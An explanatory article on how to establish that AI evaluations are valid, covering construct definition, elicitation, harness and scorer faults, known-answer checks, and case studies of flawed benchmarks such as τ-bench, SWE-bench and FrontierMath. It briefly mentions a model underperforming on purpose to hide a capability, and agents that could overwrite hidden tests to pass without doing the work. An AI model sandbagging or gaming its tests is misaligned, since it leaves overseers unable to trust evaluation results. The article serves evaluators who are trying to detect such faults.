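# Establishing the validity of AI evaluations and the competence of their evaluators

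## What must be shown before an evaluation result can be trusted?

An AI evaluation is a defined set of tasks for an AI model or agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps), with a procedure for running the tasks and scoring the results. It is meant to support a claim about the model, such as that it can write working software or that it cannot help anyone break into a bank. Developers base release decisions on such claims, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that present systemic risk. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) knew of no other jurisdiction with such a mandate, and of no standards for the quality of the evaluations. Guidance has since appeared slowly. In January 2026, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,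 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

An evaluator (the person, team or organisation that runs the evaluation) might report that a model "solved 12 of 40 network-attack tasks and therefore lacks a dangerous capability". In each task, the model works as an agent that has to break into a small simulated computer network and bring back a flag, a hidden string of characters that proves the break-in. The count of 12 could be accurate and the conclusion still false, because the conclusion also depends on the definition of the capability, the choice of tasks, the particular copy of the model tested, the effort made to get its best work, the software, the scoring rule, the statistics and the interpretation of the result, each of which can fail separately.

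### From the claim to the number

The first step is to define the construct, the abstract capability that the claim is about, which nobody can observe directly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to write down a precise definition, including what it excludes, before they run anything. "Dangerous capability" is too vague. It could mean giving a beginner useful advice or taking over a defended company network with no human help, and a score of 12 out of 40 would be different evidence for each.

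The 40 tasks stand in for that construct. If each uses only one unprotected machine, they leave out the part of a real intrusion in which the attacker moves between machines while defenders watch, and careful scoring will not make up for that omission.

An evaluation result also depends on how the model is served. Providers may run the same model with a shorter context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or with quantisation, which rounds its internal numbers to save memory. A network scan, for example, can run to thousands of lines, and a model that receives only the last few hundred may miss the line with the open port. NAAIMES warns that aggregate scores alone rarely reveal when serving has degraded a model. The guidance recommends running a few tasks first, comparing the results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigating any large gap.

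Elicitation means prompting, tooling or training a model so that its performance reflects what it can do. With too little elicitation, the score may reflect a confusing prompt or a refusal rather than the model's skill. The opposite mistake is to tune the prompts on the same tasks that supply the final score, which NAAIMES counts among the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and reporting only on the rest, which would be 8 to 12 tasks out of 40. A score over all 40 therefore implies that the evaluator tuned on separate material, hardly tuned at all, or tuned on the tasks being scored.

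The harness is the software that presents the tasks, runs the model's actions, records them and passes the output to the scorer. If it cuts off every command after 60 seconds, a slow password-guessing tool will never finish, and the record will look as though the model tried and failed. Errors in the scorer can be just as hard to notice. In this evaluation, the scorer uses a fixed rule to compare the submitted flag with the stored one, and a badly written rule can reject a correct flag because of a stray space. A written attack plan has no stored answer, so a human or AI has to grade it, and the evaluator has to check whether the grader's marks agree with those of experts.

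The analysis turns outcomes into a score with an uncertainty. A model that completes 12 of 40 tasks scores 30 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from about 18 to 45 per cent, so the result does not rule out a true success rate of 40 per cent. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fitted generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression, to the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and found that in many cases these regressions quantified the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The score also depends on how attempts are counted. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 0.2 probability of earning the point if it gets a single try, but a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if the evaluator allows ten independent tries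 and counts any success.

The remaining step is the inference from the score to the conclusion. The report does not specify what score would have counted as dangerous, so the reader cannot tell whether 12 is far below that threshold or above it. An average may also be the wrong summary. NAAIMES suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. If the 12 solved tasks include the two that most resemble an attack on a hospital, the 28 failures provide little reassurance.

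Of these faults, leaked solutions and tuning on the test raise the score, while a refusal, a truncated context or a broken scorer lowers it. An evaluator who claims that a model lacks a capability should worry most about the faults that lower the score.

### The kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim someone draws from a result. The term comes from psychometrics, the theory of educational and psychological testing, whose vocabulary *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The paper first distinguishes claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in one linear algebra textbook, from claims about a construct, which an evaluator can't measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Its list of kinds of validity does not include internal validity, which Paskov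 and colleagues define, or reliability. For reliability, the table follows the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME).

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The tasks cover all the relevant cases | Do the 40 tasks include moving between machines and evading defenders? |
| Criterion validity | The score agrees with an accepted standard, now (concurrent) or later (predictive) | Do models that score higher also do better in a realistic exercise against a defended network? |
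| Construct validity | The score reflects the intended construct and little else | Does the score track attacking skill, or memory of published solutions? |
| External validity | The result holds in other settings | Would the model also fail outside the simulation, with other tools and more time? |
| Internal validity | The result is true within the test setting and owes nothing to faults of method | Did the model fail 28 tasks, or did the harness fail some of them? |
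| Reliability | Repeated measurements give consistent scores | Would a second run also give about 12? |

Construct validity has three parts in this scheme. Structural validity means that the structure of the test should match the structure of the capability, convergent validity that scores should agree with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity that scores should not simply follow measures of something else. Salaudeen and colleagues also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the result, such as a false sense of security among regulators.

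Their main argument is that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Their example is GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a model answers such questions accurately needs little beyond content and external validity. The claim that it answers scientific questions in general needs criterion validity, but nobody had tested whether GPQA scores predict later performance on specialised assessments. A claim about general reasoning needs every kind of validity, and it was still unclear whether the questions separate reasoning from knowledge and memory.

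The claims that could be drawn from the network-attack report also differ in what they require. "The model solved 12 of these 40 tasks under these conditions" requires little more than internal validity. "It would solve about 30 per cent of similar tasks" also depends on how the evaluator chose the 40. "It lacks a dangerous capability" is a negative claim about a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues insist that an imperfect evaluation can still support a narrower claim, so the first claim can be justified even if the last is not. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

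The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his co-authors defined validity more narrowly in 2004. They argued that it belongs to the test itself, which is valid if variation in the attribute it is meant to measure causes variation in the scores. On their view, what people later do with the scores is a separate matter. Their definition is cleaner, but release decisions depend on how results are used, so the wider sense is more useful here. Authors also divide the kinds of validity differently. Paskov and colleagues, for example, place construct validity inside external validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate.

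Reliability is the term most easily mistaken for validity. Classical test theory, which Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, find implicit in nearly all current AI evaluations, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error with an average of zero. Repeat the test often enough and the error averages out. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI models are not like that, and write the score on task *i* as

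$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here θ is the true score and ε is the random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts caused by the wording of the task (*s*), settings (*r*) such as sampling temperature, which controls how much the output varies, and context (*g*) such as the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that come before the task. Averaging ten runs with the same prompt reduces ε but not the shifts. An evaluator could therefore get 12 out of 40 every time with a prompt that lowers the model's performance.

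The choice of theory also changes what a score of 12 means. Simple averaging treats every task as equally informative. Item response theory, the basis of many adaptive school tests, gives each task a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* (how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers). It sets the chance of success at σ(*a*θ − *b*), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and θ now stands for the model's underlying ability. Two models that each solve 12 tasks can then receive different ability estimates if they fail tasks with different discriminations.

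### Verification, validation and calibration

Engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) takes both definitions from the quality standard ISO 9000. Verification establishes that a product meets its specifications, while validation establishes that it meets the requirements of its intended use, so whoever validates it must know what that use is. NIST applies these definitions to AI systems, but they fit evaluations equally well. Verifying the network-attack evaluation means checking that all 40 tasks ran on the intended model, with the stated tools and time limits, and that the scorer followed its rule. Validating it means gathering evidence that the result supports the claim about danger. An evaluation can pass verification but fail validation, for example if all 40 tasks ran flawlessly but concern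 software that nobody uses any more. It can hardly pass validation without verification, because results from a broken scorer are not evidence for the claim, even if the tasks are well chosen.

"Calibration" has several meanings, and two of them conflict in this field. Calibrating a measuring instrument means comparing it with a trusted reference, then correcting the error or at least stating it. A laboratory, for example, calibrates a balance with a known weight. In an AI evaluation, the instrument that most needs calibration is usually the grader. Educational testing uses the word in the same way, and NCME's definitions of it include the procedures that bring human scorers to a desired level of agreement.

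In machine learning, calibration is a property of the model under test. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Jo and Wilson give the error for one group of predictions as

$$|\Pr(y = 1 \mid \hat{p} \in B) - \hat{p}|$$

where p̂ is the stated probability, *B* a narrow band of such probabilities and *y* = 1 a correct outcome. If the model announces 70 per cent confidence before each of ten attacks and seven succeed, the gap is zero. That tells the evaluator nothing about whether the scorer recognised the successes properly. From here on, "calibration" means the instrument sense unless the text says otherwise.

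### Where the checks come from

Other fields have long had routines for addressing these worries. The simplest is the known-answer test for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data. The tester, or the module itself at start-up, feeds the algorithm a fixed key and input and compares the output with a stored correct one. Under the US standard FIPS 140-3, a module that fails such a self-test enters an error state and must stop its cryptographic work. The same method works for the parts of an evaluation that should behave predictably. For example, an evaluator can submit a correct flag to the scorer and check that it receives the point. The method works less well for the model, whose output varies from run to run. Even in cryptography, a match on a few stored inputs does not prove that the algorithm is correct on all the others.

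Evaluations can borrow the use of controls from laboratory science. Alongside a patient's sample, a technician tests a positive control that contains the virus and a negative control that does not. If the positive control gives no signal, the patient's negative result can't be trusted, because the test would have missed the virus even if it were present. The network-attack report also claims a negative result, but it gives no indication that anyone ran a case that should have succeeded.

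To be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory must use valid methods, monitor the validity of its results and employ competent staff. The standard treats these requirements as parts of one system, so a laboratory must both check its methods and show that its staff can carry them out. AI evaluation has borrowed much more from the standard's technical requirements than from its requirements for staff.

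### Who runs evaluations

Developers test their own models before release and often during training. They know how they built and configured the model, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. Government bodies also test models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. NIST has also started a voluntary programme that tests submitted models on blind data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency cautioned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks. The remaining evaluators are independent organisations, from non-profit research groups such as METR to commercial testers. They are more distant from the developer, but often have tighter budgets and less access to the model. Paskov and colleagues read the AI Act as providing for three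 parties: the provider, the EU's AI Office, and qualified independent experts who act on the Office's behalf.

The word "qualified" in that last category raises a problem that the technical checks don't resolve. Someone has to decide that the 40 tasks represent the danger, that the prompts gave the model a fair chance and that 12 is a low number. A known-answer check can expose a broken scorer whoever runs it, but it is less clear that any check can expose poor judgement about what to test. We therefore need to ask how much checks on the procedure can establish by themselves, and what, if anything, a reader must know about the people who ran the evaluation before relying on its result.

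## How do known-answer checks show that a test and its scoring code work?

In a known-answer check, the evaluator runs all or part of the evaluation, without a model, on a case whose correct outcome is already known. If the outcome is different, the fault lies in the task, the harness or the scorer. In an invented coding task, for example, an agent receives a Python library and a report of a bug that makes the function `parse_duration` read "1h30m" as 30 minutes instead of 90. The agent can read and edit the files and run commands. When it stops, the harness runs a set of tests that the agent has never seen, and the scorer awards the point if they all pass.

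Before any model attempts the task, the evaluator puts four cases through it.

| Case | Expected | What the opposite result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution: a fix prepared in advance | Pass | A task that nobody can solve as set up, for example because of the wrong Python version, a wrong expected value in the tests or too short a time limit |
| Do-nothing agent: leaves the library as it was | Fail | Tests that never touch the bug, a scorer that counts missing output as success, or files left over from an earlier run |
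| Plausible wrong solution: reads "1h30m" correctly but "12h" as 2 hours | Fail | Tests too thin to tell a partial fix from a full one |
| Alternative correct solution: works, but by another method | Pass | Tests that enforce details of the reference solution that the bug report never mentions |

### Running the four cases

How the evaluator applies the reference solution determines what the check tests. Copying the corrected file straight into the library tests little more than the scorer. Replaying the fix through the commands, permissions and time limits that an agent would have also tests the harness, and would expose a 60-second limit on a tool that needs 90 seconds. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend automating this with an "oracle solver", a script that completes the task. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark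 for interactive agents, requires a successful replay of a stored solution before release. Any later repair creates a new version and voids the earlier runs, which is sensible because a repair can introduce a new fault.

Evaluators should run the do-nothing agent twice, once on a fresh copy of the library and once directly after the reference solution. If it fails on the fresh copy but passes after the reference solution, the reset has left the corrected file in place, and later agents may be getting credit for it.

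A wrong solution is informative only if it is nearly right, since almost any test will reject gibberish. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes sixteen deliberately broken programs, with faults such as precomputed answers, suppressed errors and mistakes at boundary values. The hidden tests rejected fifteen. The sixteenth reordered the caller's own list while sorting it, and it passed because the only test for that behaviour used a list that was already in order. In the same study, a hidden test counts as useful only if some known wrong program fails it while passing every test the agent can see. Twelve of the thirteen hidden tests met that standard.

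The alternative solution takes the most work to produce, because whoever wrote the reference solution is likely to make the same choices again. In the example, the reference might loop over the characters and add a helper function called `split_units`. A second programmer, working from the bug report alone, might use a search pattern and no helper. Both versions return 90, but the second fails if the hidden tests call `split_units` directly.

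### Scores on a scale

Many tasks are scored on a scale, such as the length of a delivery route or the accuracy of a classifier. For these tasks, the evaluator also checks that a known strong solution outscores a known weak one. This ordering check catches scoring code that gives longer routes higher scores when the task is to find short ones, or that gives every valid submission nearly the same score.

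In *InnoGym*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report this kind of validation for the scorers (which they call "evaluators") of all 18 tasks in their benchmark of open-ended engineering and science problems, most of them from past competitions. They began with 197 candidates and dropped those without accessible data, scoring code or a reference solution, and later those whose scorers they could not repair. They then reran known solutions and checked that the scores matched the competition leaderboards exactly, or were statistically very close where the method involved chance. Where the submission was not code, they also entered trivial answers, such as the same label for every item, and checked that these received valid scores lower than those of the strong solutions.

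Three of the tasks, from the ROADEF operations-research challenges, needed more than that, because the original contests ranked entrants against one another and gave no absolute score. Zhang and colleagues made a new scale that ran from the worst known result to the best, and used a logarithmic formula to place raw scores on it. They then compared the resulting ranking with the old leaderboard. Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.96 and 0.98.

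When a scorer failed a check, the team debugged it until it passed. The paper does not report how many scorers failed at first. That number would help other evaluators estimate how often a newly written or adapted scorer is wrong. Debugging against the same known solutions also makes the final pass weaker evidence that a scorer works, much as tuning prompts on the test tasks makes a score weaker evidence of ability. Holding back a few known solutions for the final check would help.

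An ordering check that compares one excellent solution with one useless one can also be too easy to pass. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) presents a harness for agents that help banks check their credit models, and tests its metrics on five scripted policies. One gave ideal answers. The other four each had a different flaw: repeating what routine software tests had already reported, escalating everything, reporting harmless differences as defects, or accepting whatever the model's developer claimed. Two simple metrics, the share of cases judged correctly and the share of planted faults found, ranked the ideal policy first but gave all four flawed policies the same scores, 4 out of 6 and 3 out of 5. Only a more detailed scheme, which counted errors such as false alarms and unnecessary requests, told them apart.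 The test included no real agents, so it doesn't show how well they work.

### Benchmarks that gave credit for nothing

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after reviewing 17 popular benchmarks for agents and the faults that others had already documented. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity, and the reporting of results. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. When they applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven, and in reporting in all ten.

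In τ-bench, an agent serves the customers of a simulated airline or shop by looking up records and changing a database. In 38 per cent of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the scorer checks only that the database is unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of them and scores 38 per cent, higher than the 35 per cent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

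The rule that doing nothing must fail needs care here, because leaving the database alone is part of the right answer. But the scorer has no evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and applied the airline's rules. One remedy is to require that lookup before awarding the point. Where that isn't practical, the evaluator can publish the do-nothing score next to the model's, so that readers can compare the model's 35 per cent with the 38 per cent earned by doing nothing.

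WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had a similar fault. Its AI grader accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Its text matching also ignored extra content, so an answer could include irrelevant material and still pass. Together these faults inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent, an error that is easy to miss but can change the rankings on a close leaderboard.

A do-nothing agent would not have exposed some of the other faults on the list. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive within the agent's reach. An agent without the password could not read the tests, but it could replace them with one that always passes and score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs. A negative control would have to cheat to expose this fault. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on vulnerable web applications, shows why a nearly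 correct attempt is also a useful control. In one type of attack, the intruder makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database log, so an agent could earn the point by writing the command anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5 per cent.

A reference solution that once passed can also stop working. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites, and by the time of the assessment, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. As a result, the score of a leading open-source agent came out 28 percentage points too low. An evaluator would notice this by rerunning the reference solutions before each evaluation instead of relying on the checks done at release.

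Readers can only take such checks into account if evaluators report them, and eight of the ten benchmarks came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. Several documentation schemes now have a place for this information. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a questionnaire of 27 questions, lists pilots with "known-good and known-bad systems" as one way to validate an evaluation, since they show whether the scores separate the two. It also lists negative controls among the measures of robustness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about the diagnostics that evaluators used to find scoring artefacts before the main run.

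These are places to record a check, but evaluators can leave them empty or fill them with something else. Bordes and colleagues completed their own form for three well-known benchmarks, and none of the entries on validation describes a known-good and known-bad pilot. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they write that experienced programmers wrote the problems by hand and that each has several test cases. These details suggest care, but they don't show whether anyone ran a wrong program to see it fail. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives a fuller example. It discusses its benchmark under each of the three parts of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and names the missing comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

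### Breaking the scorer on purpose

Known-answer checks are themselves software, or instructions for using it, and they can miss defects. According to Ahmadi Achachlouei, an early version of the bank-validation harness passed all 15 of its own checks while containing three defects. A later version passed all 41 with five other defects, and a third passed all 62 with one more.

Some of these defects were elementary. In one, the program that compared a candidate with the reference never ran the candidate, so every comparison passed. In another, the candidate and the reference shared code, so a mistake in that code would have affected both and gone undetected. A third removed missing answers from the denominator, so an agent could improve its error rate by not responding. None of the checks tested for these faults, and adding more checks of the same kind would not have helped. The author found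 the defects in AI-assisted design reviews. No independent auditor has examined the harness, so it may have other defects.

Software engineers address this problem with mutation testing. They make copies of a program, put a known fault in each, and see whether the tests fail. An evaluator can do the same with a scorer. One copy might pass everything, another might ignore the final state of the files, and a third might reject a correct answer because of a capital letter. If the known-answer checks still pass on a faulty copy, they would also have missed that fault had it arisen by accident.

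Ahmadi Achachlouei built sixteen such copies to reproduce the nine defects. Three went undetected until the author wrote new checks aimed at them. The current suite of 64 checks rejects all sixteen, but the author acknowledges that this mainly shows that the old defects have not come back. The suite can still miss paraphrased hints about the answer. Three such hints that the author added to the case files each passed all 64 checks.

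*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) used the technique on a larger scale, after a serious fault in scores from τ-bench. The scorer works out what the database should look like at the end of a task by running the reference solution in the same database the agent used. It then returns a correct verdict but never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it reads the verdict only once. Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended, which compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

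Chen had an archive of 4,320 runs, all but 137 of which had gone through this faulty step. Chen repeated the recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the end states, which reduced the number of database passes from 4,194 to 2,883 and the overall success rate from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. The four agents each lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and the agent that had been first fell to third. A scoring fault therefore can't be assumed to affect all models equally and leave their ranking intact.

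Chen then tested eight checks against deliberately broken scorers. Three were known-answer controls: an agent that accomplishes nothing (or only claims to have done the work) must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must pass. The other five checked that scoring leaves the database unchanged and does not depend on the order of the runs. Chen wrote 21 broken versions of the scorer and applied them to two τ-bench domains and one synthetic domain. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the broken scorer demonstrably behaved differently from the sound one. The checks caught 54 of those and raised no false alarms on the repaired scorer. All three misses came from the same version, which suppresses an internal error. The check designed for that situation works only when the error is visible, so it recorded "not applicable".

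That is a sensitivity of about 95 per cent, but only for faults that Chen thought of. Without the do-nothing control, the checks would have missed 15 of the detected faults, and without the alternative spelling, they would have missed five. Removing the reference solution would have made no difference, because other checks caught everything it caught. This partly reflects the choice of faults, most of which made the scorer too lenient or left the database altered. It also makes sense because a correct solution passes a lenient scorer as well as a sound one. An evaluator who runs only the reference solution therefore skips the cases most likely to reveal undeserved credit.

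### Why one correct solution is not enough

A reference solution also says little about whether the tests will accept other correct solutions. Suppose that an evaluator could draw *n* correct solutions at random from all those that agents might write, and that all *n* pass. With 95 per cent confidence, the share of correct solutions that the tests wrongly reject is then at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

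Ahmadi Achachlouei uses this bound for failures by agents, but the arithmetic is the same here. With one accepted solution the bound is 95 per cent, which is too high to be useful. With twelve it is about 22 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299. Near-copies of one solution do not count separately. The reference solution is weaker evidence than a randomly drawn one, because its author often wrote the tests to go with it.

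SWE-bench Verified shows that tests can pass known-answer checks and still reject working solutions. It contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with a bug report and the fix that the project's developers accepted. Each problem had to pass two known-answer checks. Some of its tests had to fail on the original code, and all had to pass after the accepted fix. Three software engineers also reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

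In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix. The tests for one problem, from the code-checking tool pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report does not mention that name, so a correct solution that doesn't use it fails before the tests examine it. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library sympy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. A solution written by someone who had seen only the description would have exposed either fault.

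OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems behind that figure are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover 362 of the 500, and lenient tests are most likely to go unnoticed there, since nobody has a reason to investigate when a model passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents passing with incorrect fixes in 5.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Audits of other benchmarks can also miss undeserved passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for instance, examined 150 runs that scorers had marked as failures, so it could find only undeserved failures.

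OpenAI recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited its 731 public tasks as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of them. A team of AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4 per cent of the 731), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes one person's separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

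A model can pass a task even if the task is broken. The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 of 731. If the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes may have come from tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1 per cent that the agents' review found. Other passes may have come from models that guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Because flawed tests can wrongly fail some models and wrongly pass others, adding a fixed amount to the total can't correct it.

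### When the known answer is wrong

This check cannot detect a wrong reference solution. The evaluator submits the stored answer and the scorer compares it with that same stored answer, so the two match even when the answer is wrong. A model that gives the correct answer then gets no point.

FrontierMath, a benchmark maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. After human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems and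 left 338 problems in the set. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of the original 350, which agrees with both figures. It adds that the changes affected problem statements as well as scoring references, so the 42 per cent covers more than wrong answers.

*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's short summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, as one would expect if the errors mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The higher scores also mean that the old benchmark understated what models could do, which matters most for claims that models lack a capability.

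The remedy is a second, independent solution. Another mathematician can solve the problem without seeing the stored answer, or the evaluator can look for problems where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Models can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, but it helps the evaluator choose which problems an expert should check. As problems get harder, fewer people can solve them independently, and FrontierMath had already used experts.

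An evaluation can also avoid wrong answer keys by not using stored answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To earn a point, a model must prove or disprove one in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step of a proof. Because nobody had solved the conjectures when they were chosen, the evaluator has no reference solutions. A theorem with a known proof can still show that the proof checker works, but it cannot show that a particular conjecture is solvable within the budget, or that its Lean translation matches what the mathematicians meant.

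### What a pass leaves open

If every known case gives the expected result, the evaluator has good evidence that the scorer separates correct answers from incorrect ones on similar cases. This doesn't establish that the task measures the capability named in the claim. Suppose a model was trained on a public web page that contains the fix for `parse_duration`. The model reproduces the fix, the hidden tests pass, and the scorer correctly awards the point because the code works. The result still does not show that the model can repair unfamiliar software.

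OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems in SWE-bench Verified. Memory also helped models pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the description had not spelled out, along with the software release in which the parameter might have appeared. Replacing the faulty tests would make the scoring fairer, but the models would still have seen the problems.

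Evaluators therefore need to examine the tasks separately from the scorer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which uses benchmarks of undesirable behaviour, describes a manual review of roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. Its criteria include that the stored labels are correct and that the responses show the behaviour in question rather than a misunderstanding of the set-up. A benchmark with correct labels could still fail the second criterion, and running a reference solution would not reveal the problem.

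A reference solution also bypasses the model, so it can't reveal whether a model would misread the prompt, refuse the request or lose the first half of a long file. If it passes, that shows the task can be solved, but not that a capable model would solve it with the same prompt, tools and time. To learn that, the evaluator has to run a model already known to have the capability.

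## How can a failure to find a capability be trusted?

A model that completes a task has usually shown that it can, provided the scorer is sound and the answer was not memorised. A failure has more possible causes. The model in the network-attack evaluation failed 28 of its 40 tasks. It may lack the skill, but it may also have misread the prompt, run out of budget, refused to attack anything or underperformed on purpose, or the provider may have served a degraded copy of the model. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding refusals and faults in tool use when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts (full records of test runs) from its own evaluations.

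Even if each of these five alternatives is uncommon, together they can often hide a capability. If each one hid a real capability in one case out of ten, independently of the others, the evaluation would detect the capability in only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the models that have it. This share is the evaluation's sensitivity. How far to trust a claim that a model "could not do it" depends on how strong the evidence is that sensitivity is high.

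### Testing the set-up on known results

The easiest check is to reproduce a score that the developer has published for the same model. A much lower score suggests that the way the model is being run is degrading its performance. Besides shortened contexts and rounded numbers, NAAIMES lists bugs in the software that runs the model, a wrong chat template (the formatting that separates the user's words from the model's) and configuration changes at the provider. The risk is highest when evaluators host the model themselves.

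NAAIMES suggests making the comparison on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which is enough to expose a large fault but little else. Suppose the published score is 80 per cent and the degraded copy would score 60. On five items, the degraded copy would get four or more right about 34 per cent of the time, and a sound copy would get three or fewer right about 26 per cent of the time. On 100 items, an evaluator who investigated any score of 72 or below would miss the degraded copy less than 1 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm about a sound one roughly 3 per cent of the time.

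The comparison is fair only if the tools, number of attempts and reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) match the developer's. The tasks should also be about as long as the real ones, because short questions won't reveal a truncated context. Even a perfect match on a mathematics benchmark doesn't show that the model will cooperate when asked to break into a network. To check for cooperation, the evaluator has to know whether the provider's safeguards were on and look for refusals in the failed runs.

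A positive control gives more direct evidence. The evaluator takes a model known to be good at network attacks and runs it with the same prompts, tools, limits and scorer. If that model also fails, the evaluator can conclude little about the model under test from its 28 failures.

A control model that only just has the capability is more informative than a far stronger one, which may work around a confusing instruction that would stop a weaker model. Models also respond differently to the same wording, and NAAIMES warns that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better prompt. A successful control is therefore better evidence that the tasks and harness work than that the prompt suits the model being tested.

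### Raising the budget until the score stops rising

Evaluators limit how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. A model that fails with two million tokens might succeed with twenty million. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the evaluation at several budgets and seeing whether the score is still rising at the largest. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) considers a raw score sufficient if extra spending hardly changes it, but says the metric has to account for the returns on spending if they are high.

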